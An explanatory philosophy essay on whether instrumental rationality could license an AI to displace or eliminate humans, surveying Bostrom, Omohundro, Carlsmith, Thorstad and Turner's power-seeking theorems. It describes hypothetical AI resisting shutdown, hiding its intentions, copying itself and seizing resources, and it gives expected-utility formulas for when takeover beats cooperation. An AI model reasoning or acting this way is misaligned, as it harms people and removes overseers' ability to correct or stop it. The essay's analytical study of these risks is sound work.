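# Could instrumental rationality license AI agents to displace or eliminate humans?

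## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a highly instrumentally rational AI agent would have grounds to displace or even kill humans while pursuing a goal that is not itself hostile.

Suppose an AI system's only task is to calculate the decimal digits of pi, and it runs in a data centre on a grid that also supplies a city. On hot afternoons the grid operator cuts the data centre's share so that people can run their air conditioning, and the calculation slows down. The system, which can plan, works out that it would calculate more digits if the city used less power, or if no human could cut the data centre's supply. What would it be rational for the system to do about the people?

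The answer depends on what it means for rationality to license an act. It may mean that rationality *recommends* the act, because taking over the grid is, given what the system believes, the best available means to more digits. It may mean that rationality *makes the act likely*, so that anyone who knew the system's goal and abilities should expect it to try. Or it may mean that rationality *justifies* the act, so that the system would do no wrong by taking over the grid, and perhaps ought to.

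Human examples show how these meanings differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) recounts one from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is his only escape. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames kill him. It was rational for him to leave through the window, but he didn't. The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do so. Pressing it fits his aims, but if what people ought to do depends on what is of independent value, he presumably ought not to press it.

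The pi-calculating machine comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which set out much of the vocabulary for this subject. Bostrom wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do. He treats whether their behaviour would be morally justifiable as a separate question, so his conclusions do not justify what the machine does.

Displacement means taking control or resources from humans, who may stay alive. Elimination means human extinction. If the system took over the circuit breakers and gave itself priority at peak hours, it would displace the city's residents from control of their own power supply. The argument could stop there, because cutting off the residents' power would free as much electricity as killing them would. Elimination needs a further premise, such as that surviving humans would take the grid back or that the system has a use for the matter in their bodies.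 Bostrom supplies both in a footnote, where he says that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. The pi machine's final goal is to calculate digits of pi. Electricity and its own survival are instrumental goals, because it can't calculate digits without power or after it has been switched off. Agents with very different final goals may share instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bostrom calls this claim instrumental convergence.

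The usual way to make "best means" precise is expected utility. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes the standard theory, on which an agent acts rationally when it maximises the utility of the possible outcomes of its act, weighted by their probability. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is how likely the agent thinks the outcome is if it does *a*, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. In an invented example, suppose the machine's utility is the number of digits it calculates. If it leaves the grid alone, it will certainly reach 10 trillion digits. If it tries to seize the grid, it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 trillion and a 10 per cent chance that engineers shut it down at zero. Seizure then has an expected utility of 900 trillion, against 10 trillion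 for leaving the grid alone. If the chance of success fell below 1 per cent, leaving the grid alone would have the higher expected utility. In both cases, people affect the result only through their effect on the number of digits calculated.

Utility has to be something other than a record of what the agent does. Hubin points out that if we read an agent's preferences directly from its behaviour, the agent cannot fail to maximise its utility, and the theory no longer recommends anything. So the claim that rationality recommends the seizure presupposes that the machine has a goal its conduct could fail to serve.

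Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this means-ends skill, together with the prediction and planning it needs. This is much less than people usually mean by wisdom or good sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with normal concern for his future pains, except that he never minds a pain due on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, this man will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at working out how to get what he prefers, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

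In this usage, a superintelligence is an agent whose instrumental reasoning far exceeds that of any human. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defines the related idea of a superhuman AI as one that would outperform the best human at all or almost all tasks, from research to running a company. Neither definition specifies what the system is trying to achieve.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that independence explicitly. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. For example, a highly intelligent agent could have calculating pi as its final goal, just as it could have helping people. The thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis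 false if taken literally and defends a restricted version, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not give the probability that any laboratory will build a pi maximiser, and Bostrom adds that it does not mean it is easy in practice to give a system whatever goal one likes. If the thesis is right, we cannot assume that a system clever enough to seize a power grid would also be too wise to want to. Some philosophers dispute this, holding that good reasoning would lead an agent to revise a harmful goal.

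### Hume on reason and desire

The separation of intelligence from goals has an eighteenth-century precedent in Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and arithmetic only shows him how much to pay. People use reason to learn which causes have which effects, but if a person cares about neither the cause nor the effect, knowing the connection between them will not move him to act. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

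Hume also argued that reason cannot contradict a desire, or "passion" as he called it. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a passion, like being thirsty or being over five feet tall, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with truth. He thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the judgment. This is why he made the notorious remark that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason.

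On Hume's account, a machine that preferred a few more digits of pi to the survival of a city would break no rule of reason, but its preference would have no support from reason either. In the sentence just before his remark about the finger, Hume writes that where no false belief or ineffective means is involved, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion.

The orthogonality thesis can draw on this picture, but Bostrom argues that it does not have to. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its makers might even have built it so differently from a human that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

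### Why a good means may still be unjustified

Immanuel Kant noticed that skill requires the same thing of a doctor who means to cure a patient and a poisoner who means to kill one, which is to take the steps needed to achieve their ends. Instrumental rationality has to apply to both, or it could not explain what makes a poisoner clever. The difficulty is to state this demand so that it applies to the poisoner without implying that he should kill.

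The obvious way to state the instrumental principle is that if you intend an end, and believe you will reach it only by intending a certain means, you are required to intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If "required" implies "ought", he ought to intend the killing because he intends to stay in power. Anyone could then create a reason for murder by adopting a goal that called for it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* cites Michael Bratman's 1981 discussion of "bootstrap rationality". Broome later argued the related point that intentions are not themselves reasons.

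The best-known repair, which Broome defended in 1999, moves the word "required" to the front of the sentence. The two versions look like this:

- Narrow scope: if (you intend the end and believe the means necessary), then you are required to (intend the means).
- Wide scope: you are required to make it the case that (if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you intend the means).

The wide-scope norm forbids a combination of attitudes but does not specify which of them to change. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* summarizes it as a requirement to either intend the means or not intend the end. The ruler can comply by giving up power. The pi machine can comply by giving up the aim of calculating as many digits as possible, or by settling for the number that its ration of electricity allows. It would then be as coherent as if it had seized the grid,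 so its coherence cannot justify the seizure.

This repair has its own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that the ways of satisfying the wide-scope norm do not seem equally rational. An agent could satisfy it by dropping its belief that the means is necessary, but dropping a well-founded belief just because it is awkward seems like poor reasoning. The worry is sharper for an AI whose makers have fixed its final goal so firmly that it cannot give it up, because taking the means may then be its only coherent option. The encyclopedia discusses a human version, in which a person has an unalterable intention to kill his boss. It sets out a reply drawn from Joseph Raz, that on this occasion being instrumentally rational has no value and the person has no reason to be so. The reply seems right for AI too, since a goal that an agent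 cannot drop helps us predict what it will do but gives us no further reason to allow it.

Some philosophers think that intentions can supply modest reasons. If two cans of beans are equally good, deciding on the left one may give someone a reason that breaks the tie. Broome rejects even this. If the view is true, it covers ties between acceptable options, and killing a rival and sparing him are not tied in that way.

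Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, makes a more ambitious criticism. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), she argues that reason cannot require people to take the means to their ends unless it also requires them to have certain ends. In her view, to will an end is to commit oneself to it as a law one gives oneself, and the instrumental norm gets its authority from that commitment. Someone who always failed to pursue their ends out of idleness or fear would never really will anything, and would hardly count as an agent. If she is right, the pi machine needs some norm that supports its end before rationality can require it to carry out the seizure. The Stanford entry raises two doubts. First, people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and they can still be rational or irrational about the means. Second, a single lapse does not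 destroy anyone's agency, so the argument does not explain what is wrong with it.

Hubin answers her on behalf of the Humeans, who ground an agent's reasons in its desires or values. Critics suppose that an end can give an agent reason to take the means only if there is a reason for the end. Hubin denies this by analogy with law. H. L. A. Hart held that a statute is valid because it meets the tests in a legal system's most basic rule, while the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid and a society simply accepts it. Hubin argues that an agent's ultimate ends are likewise brute facts about its psychology, and that to call an act "rationally advisable" is to say that it stands in the right relation to those facts.

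On the Humean view, rational advice only describes how things look from the standpoint of the agent's own values, and the person who gives it need not endorse the act. Hubin accepts this, and would urge people whose fundamental values are Nazi ones to act *against* the reasons those values give them. So the Humean can agree that rationality recommends taking the grid and still say that the machine should be stopped. Korsgaard and Hubin disagree about nearly everything here, but neither holds that the machine's means-ends reasoning alone justifies what it does.

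A stricter Humean might hold that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental* that if instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, it is not always rational to be moral. On that view, the machine may have no reason of its own to hold back. But it might still wrong the people of the city, and they might have no reason to let it proceed.

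### Two routes to removing humans

Arguments that an AI may permissibly remove humans are of two kinds. In the first, humans are obstacles to the agent's final goal because they use what it needs or could interfere, and removing them is the most effective remedy. This kind of argument does not require a low opinion of humans, and the pi machine need not have any opinion of them. The argument can show that removal is the recommended act, if the calculation favors it, and can help to show that removal is likely, if people build systems that have such goals and act on them. It cannot show that removal is justified without a further premise about why the goal should take priority.

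The other route supplies such a premise, which is that humans are worth less. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. The argument is that moral status rises with some capacity such as intelligence, that a superintelligence would have more of this capacity than any human, and that a being of higher status may override those of lower status when their interests conflict. Because this route does aim to justify displacing or eliminating humans, it has to meet the standard of impartiality, the principle that no one's interests get extra weight merely because of whose they are.

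An agent that cannot show it is worth more may instead appeal to an agent-relative reason, which applies to the agent because of its own relation to the matter, such as "this is my goal". Humans rely on such reasons when they favour their own children. The city's residents also have agent-relative reasons, and theirs count against giving up the power supply.

A system might follow either route without the other. A system whose utility function counted only digits would find that seizing the grid was the best means, even if it judged every human to be worth more than itself. Another system might be sure that humans were worth less than itself and still not want anything they had.

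## From almost any goal to humans as obstacle or resource

The best-known argument that an AI would treat humans as obstacles starts with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. In his conference presentation of the paper that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he predicts that unless its designers took great care, a powerful chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

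Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Like the pi machine, the robot has to stay on to pursue its goal, whether or not it fears death. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want.

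### The steps of the argument

Omohundro's argument and Bostrom's later version can be set out in five steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the world over some period.
2. It will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
3. Humans can switch it off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use.
4. So it would achieve more of its goal if humans lost the power to do these things.
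5. If it understands this and can take that power away at a low enough cost, instrumental rationality recommends that it do so.

An ordinary chess program does not meet the first condition. It searches only through board positions, which don't include a person reaching for the plug. Omohundro's robot needs a goal that concerns chess games as events in the world, and a model of the world good enough to predict what could prevent them.

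The argument also assumes that the agent pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro supports this assumption with the expected utility theorem, a result from economics. He argues that an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without improving their position. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such flaws in itself and remove them if doing so takes few enough resources. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by holding somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

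For the second step, Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that would serve a wide range of final goals. He qualifies each of them:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software can copy itself, so the loss of one copy may not matter |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with another goal would work towards that one instead | Changing the goal might win the trust of partners |
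| Better reasoning | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Knowledge has costs, and an agent with reliable advisers may need less of it |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing a technology may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | The agent can build more, compute more and defend itself better | The agent may lack a cheap way to acquire or use them |

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes a better outcome possible. Bostrom argues that even a very modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent gathers. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check would help less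 than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The example assumes that the extra checks don't require the agent to give up anything it cares about.

Bostrom argues that in many situations the pi machine would have an instrumental reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate threats. Its makers might be able to make promoting human welfare its best strategy. But if circumstances changed and it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, he argues, it would turn against humanity immediately.

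### Indifference rather than hostility

None of the five steps involves hatred of humans or a judgment about what they are worth. An agent following these steps would reason about the people who control its power supply in the same way as it would about a river that threatened to flood its servers. Omohundro similarly argues that a system that wants resources for its goal has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

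Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, they write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". They imagine a superintelligence with many strange goals, perhaps millions, rather than a single goal such as chess. In their view, happy, living, free humans are not the best way to satisfy any of those goals.

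Yudkowsky and Soares also give humans a larger role, as potential builders of rival superintelligences. A second superintelligence might destroy the first or force it to share the universe's resources, so the first has reason to stop humans from building another, and it does not control how long it has to do so. They think this pressure might make a young AI act before it is ready. Otherwise they expect it to hide its intentions, place copies of itself where nobody will look, and build factories and supply chains that it controls. It would then remove humans' ability to interfere. They think a coalition of superintelligences that had agreed how to divide the resources would have the same reason to keep out newcomers.

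Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these strategies serve "almost" any goal, and they accept that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about humans. But they think that current training methods give developers little control over which goals emerge, and that a system that did not care about humans would be dangerous whatever its other goals.

Indifference is still an assumption about the agent's goals. The argument requires that the agent give human lives no weight, or too little to outweigh the gains from takeover. Much of the dispute is about whether AI systems will have such goals.

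### How much convergence the argument needs

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them:

- *Goal Realization:* certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
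- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier analysis of Omohundro's paper, drew part of this distinction. It separated the weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with the drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would.

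Thorstad points out that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence. This inference can fail because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large sum of money. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more money, and very few want to rule the world, partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

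The bank example works because Thorstad has other values that count against the robbery. The chess robot values only chess, so if robbing a bank were a safe way to get more chess, it would have no reason not to do it, and little more would be needed to get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. The example therefore does not refute Omohundro's claim about a single-minded robot, but it does show that we cannot extend that claim to all intelligent agents without knowing what else they value.

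Thorstad's main target is a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), Carlsmith examined the possibility that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their plans.
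2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe to more than 10 per cent. Thorstad concentrates on the premises about alignment and power-seeking, because these depend on instrumental convergence. He mostly leaves aside whether the technology is feasible and whether humans losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to seek power because power is useful for so many goals. He also expects alignment to be difficult, partly because it is hard to find useful goals that power would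 not serve.

### Would training produce such an agent?

Defenders of the argument could answer the bank example by saying that AI systems will not share Thorstad's scruples. On this view, developers will deploy misaligned agents, which will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not worth fearing.

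He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. An agent might give far too little weight to humans' loss of power, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might care about some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm to humans, which he calls *rapid swamping*. An agent of the second kind could care about humans quite a lot and still remove them from power.

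One reason researchers give for expecting severe misalignment is that developers reward a substitute for what they want. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to run more medical trials. Real cases are much milder. In one, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head.

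A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Developers might not detect such errors in a more capable system, because its workings are hard to interpret and it might have reason to hide its goals.

Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will become catastrophic. The examples mostly involve very simple systems, and language models already have a good understanding of moral norms and of what people mean by their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would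 infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the work, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad also expects goal errors to become rarer as developers train more capable systems in a wider range of environments.

If we read Russell's example as a prediction that AI systems will misunderstand us, this exchange is decent evidence against it. A modern language model is unlikely to interpret "cure cancer" as "give everyone cancer". The exchange is weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because the model was only answering questions and had nothing to gain or lose. A system that understood human values perfectly but was indifferent to them could have given the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be foolish to announce its plans.

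Carlsmith had already accepted part of the general criticism before Thorstad's paper appeared. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith 2025), he says that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague and that he had done so himself. We have to compare an AI's best plan for gaining power with its best alternative, taking all of its motivations into account, rather than only check whether some part of its motivation favours power.

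He still thinks that developers are likely to build agents of the relevant kind, because people want AI systems that can make and carry out plans to produce results in the world, such as growing a company over the next five years. Some of these systems might acquire longer-term goals that nobody intended. For example, a system trained to be harmless might interpret harmlessness as minimising harm even in the distant future.

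Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), explains why so little convergence may be enough. He argues that the classic versions of the argument rely on AI so capable that it could take over the world very easily, with very little risk and by many methods. Such an AI could choose to take over without a strong desire for power, simply because it expected to do slightly better by its own standards afterwards. Carlsmith suspects that what many sceptics actually doubt is that AI will ever be so powerful, and that they would worry much more if they assumed it would be.

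An AI with many methods available might also find one that its scruples do not rule out. If developers gave it a firm aversion to killing humans, for example, it might find a way to cause their deaths that does not match its internal definition of killing. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. It is serious for rules about particular methods, but less so for an AI that objects to humans losing control, since every method of takeover has that result. Carlsmith suggests that the problem might not be so hard in practice if developers could reliably make a system averse to lying, hacking, manipulating people and taking over as such.

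Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question whether developers can select AI goals well enough to avoid those that favour takeover. He cites a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that doesn't mean a particular car probably won't work, because its manufacturer did not arrange the parts at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would favour takeover, developers may be able to select from the minority that would not. Thorstad's reply leaves the case for catastrophe incomplete, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. Other researchers have tried to avoid the dispute about training by proving mathematically that most goals favour seeking power.

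### When takeover is the better bet

The choice between cooperation and takeover can be written as a comparison of expected utilities. Shulman (2010) made an early version of this point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, arguing that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity would have less motive for conflict and a lower chance of winning.

Suppose an AI is certain to get 1 unit of whatever it values if it cooperates with humans. If it attempts a takeover, it gets 1,000 units with probability *p* and nothing if it fails. These numbers are invented, and a realistic estimate would have to include human resistance and the gains from trade.

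If the AI values every unit equally, the attempt has an expected utility of 1,000*p*. This exceeds 1 whenever *p* is greater than 0.001, so the AI should try to take over even if it expects to fail 998 times out of 1,000.

Now suppose that the AI's utility cannot rise above 1.1, however many units it gets. Cooperation still gives it 1, but a successful takeover now gives it only 1.1. Attempting a takeover is better only if 1.1*p* is greater than 1, which means *p* must exceed about 0.909, so an AI with a 90 per cent chance of success would do better to cooperate.

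In another case, the AI again values every unit equally but counts the harm to humans as a loss of 2,000, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attempt's expected utility is then 1,000*p* − 2,000. Even if success were certain, this would be −1,000, so takeover is the worse choice at any probability of success.

A single formula covers all of these cases. Let *C* be the value of cooperation, *T* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *H* the loss from harming humans. If *T* is greater than *F*, takeover has the higher expected utility when

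*p* > (*C* + *H* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

These quantities correspond roughly to the factors in Carlsmith's framework: how satisfied the AI is without takeover, how much it would gain from success, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do, and how much it dislikes failure. In the uncapped case with no concern for humans, if the AI loses 100 units when it fails, the required probability of success rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

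The formula also shows why some concern for humans may not be enough. With a possible gain of 1,000 units, a loss of 100 for harming humans raises the required probability of success only to about 10 per cent. A loss of 2,000 rules out takeover, but only because the gain is limited to 1,000. If a successful takeover were worth a million units, the same loss of 2,000 would leave takeover as the better choice at any probability above about 0.2 per cent. This is a numerical example of Thorstad's rapid swamping.

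A cap on utility protects humans while takeover is risky, but if success is almost certain, even a gain in utility from 1 to 1.1 gives the AI a reason to take over. This is how Bostrom's paperclip maker, whose goal is 32 paperclips, ends up seeking unlimited resources. Carlsmith, discussing a similar AI that wants a single paperclip, observes that even a 1 per cent chance of losing the paperclip in a failed takeover would make the plan less appealing. A capped goal dependably protects humans only if cooperation already brings the AI to the cap, or if something else it values counts against takeover.

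An AI's incentive to acquire resources also depends on how soon it must achieve its goal. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing from computing power that would take a month to seize. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are short enough for this to apply, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems whose goals extend indefinitely into the future.

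The argument therefore applies to some goals more than others. It is strongest for an agent that cares about long-term outcomes in the world, always gains from more resources, and gives little weight to what humans lose. If the agent would lose almost nothing by taking over, even a slight gain can be enough, but it must still care less about humans' loss of control than about that gain.

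## What the formal results on power and survival show

To prove that seeking power is rational for most goals, a theorist needs a way to count goals. The usual method is to draw a goal at random from all the goals the agent could have and work out what a rational agent with that goal would choose. If the same choice is best on most draws, we can predict it without knowing what the agent wants.

### A goal drawn at random

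Suppose an agent can let its operators shut it down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose freely among *n* other outcomes. We draw a value for each of the *n* + 1 outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Every outcome then has the same chance of being the most valuable, which gives:

P(shutdown is best) = 1/(*n* + 1)

P(staying on is best) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

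If staying on gives the agent nine outcomes to choose from, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will prefer to stay on. One of the nine is probably better, by the agent's own standards, than the outcome it gets by shutting down, so it can prefer to stay on without valuing its own survival.

We learn much less about what the agent would do next. Any one outcome, such as seizing the power grid, has only a 1/(*n* + 1), or 10 per cent, chance of being best. If five of the nine outcomes involved seizing the grid, the probability of seizure would be 50 per cent. So a prediction about harm to humans depends on how many of the outcomes are harmful, which the random draw doesn't determine.

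The 90 per cent figure also depends on how we divide the future into outcomes. If we count two ways of being shut down as separate outcomes, it falls to about 82 per cent. The example also assumes that the agent loses nothing by staying on.

### Turner and colleagues' theorems

The best-known theorems of this kind are in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad sets out a simplified version of their model, in which the agent never randomises between actions. The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and its value is the sum of the rewards it will bring, discounted in this way.

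Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over possible rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

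For example, suppose we draw every reward uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can choose from nine such states, the power is 9/10.

The theorems don't require a uniform draw, because Turner and colleagues rely on symmetry. Take any beliefs about the agent's rewards, and consider all the versions you get by reassigning the rewards among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the reverse. They also need a way to say that one state offers more options than another. State A's possibilities *contain a copy* of state B's if, after we swap the labels of some pairs of states, everything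 the agent could do from B is also something it could do from A. They prove two results:

- *States with more options have more power.* If A's possibilities contain a copy of B's, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions, however patient the agent is.
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose one action leads to A and another to B, and no other action leads to any of the states that the agent could reach from them. If A's possibilities contain a copy of B's, then going to A is at least as likely to be optimal as going to B, for most reward functions.

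Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. In the right-hand room it can move between two states and stay in either one indefinitely. In the left-hand room it can also move between two states, but it can stay in only one of them. So for most reward functions, going right is at least as good a choice as going left, and going left is at least as good a choice as shutting down.

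An individual agent may still prefer shutdown. Thorstad describes an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of the two states in the left-hand room, 1 to each of the two in the right-hand room, and 0 to everything else. This agent will shut itself down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the right-hand states, a patient agent will go right instead.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

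### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humans

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern shutdown. Their conjecture about resources goes well beyond these theorems, and Thorstad's first complaint is that they give little argument for it. If we already knew that an agent was trying to disempower humanity, the theorems would help explain why we couldn't switch it off. But an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Power in their sense is just the ability to achieve one's own goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too.

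*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that instrumental convergence does not make shutdown resistance a catastrophic risk without strong premises about when the agent's acts would lead to an existential catastrophe. Resisting shutdown would still displace humans in a minor way, because the operators would lose control of the off switch.

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would survive a simple redesign, which replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move freely between but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its possibilities contain copies of those in both rooms, so by the same theorem entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the small example, splitting shutdown into 91 dreams would cut the probability of staying on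 from 90 per cent to 9 per cent.

One response is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could make them safe by telling them about it. A more plausible response, with which Thorstad has some sympathy, is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and treat them as a single outcome. But this gives up counting states, because the states in the original example may also be alike in every respect the agent cares about. The Dreamland objection doesn't show that agents would accept shutdown. An agent with a goal about the outside world would probably dislike Dreamland as much as being switched off, but we would know this from its goal, not from the number of states.

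Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. If blackmail and murder are added as options, there are 24 ways to assign four values to the four acts, and 18 of them favour a crime, but this doesn't raise his chance of being a criminal to 75 per cent. Similarly, he argues, it would not be mere luck if a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning preferred shutting down to disempowering humanity.

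This argument is convincing when applied to Thorstad, because we know a lot about how people come by their values. Whether it is convincing for an AI system depends on how reliably training selects good values over bad ones, so we can't use the theorems to bypass the dispute about training.

### Why survival may get only even odds

Thorstad doubts that random goals can predict what a real agent would do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts them for the sake of argument and finds that they support much less than Bostrom claimed. In Gallow's model, a superintelligent agent assigns a value to every possible course of events, including its own actions. An agent that wants to calculate pi might, for example, dislike stopping to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow draws these values independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average.

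He proves that, for any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. If it makes only one choice, between an action that keeps it running and one that doesn't, it has an even chance of choosing to keep running. When it has more than two actions to choose from, some may be more likely than others to be the best, but each has some chance. With three actions, that chance is at least 25 per cent for each.

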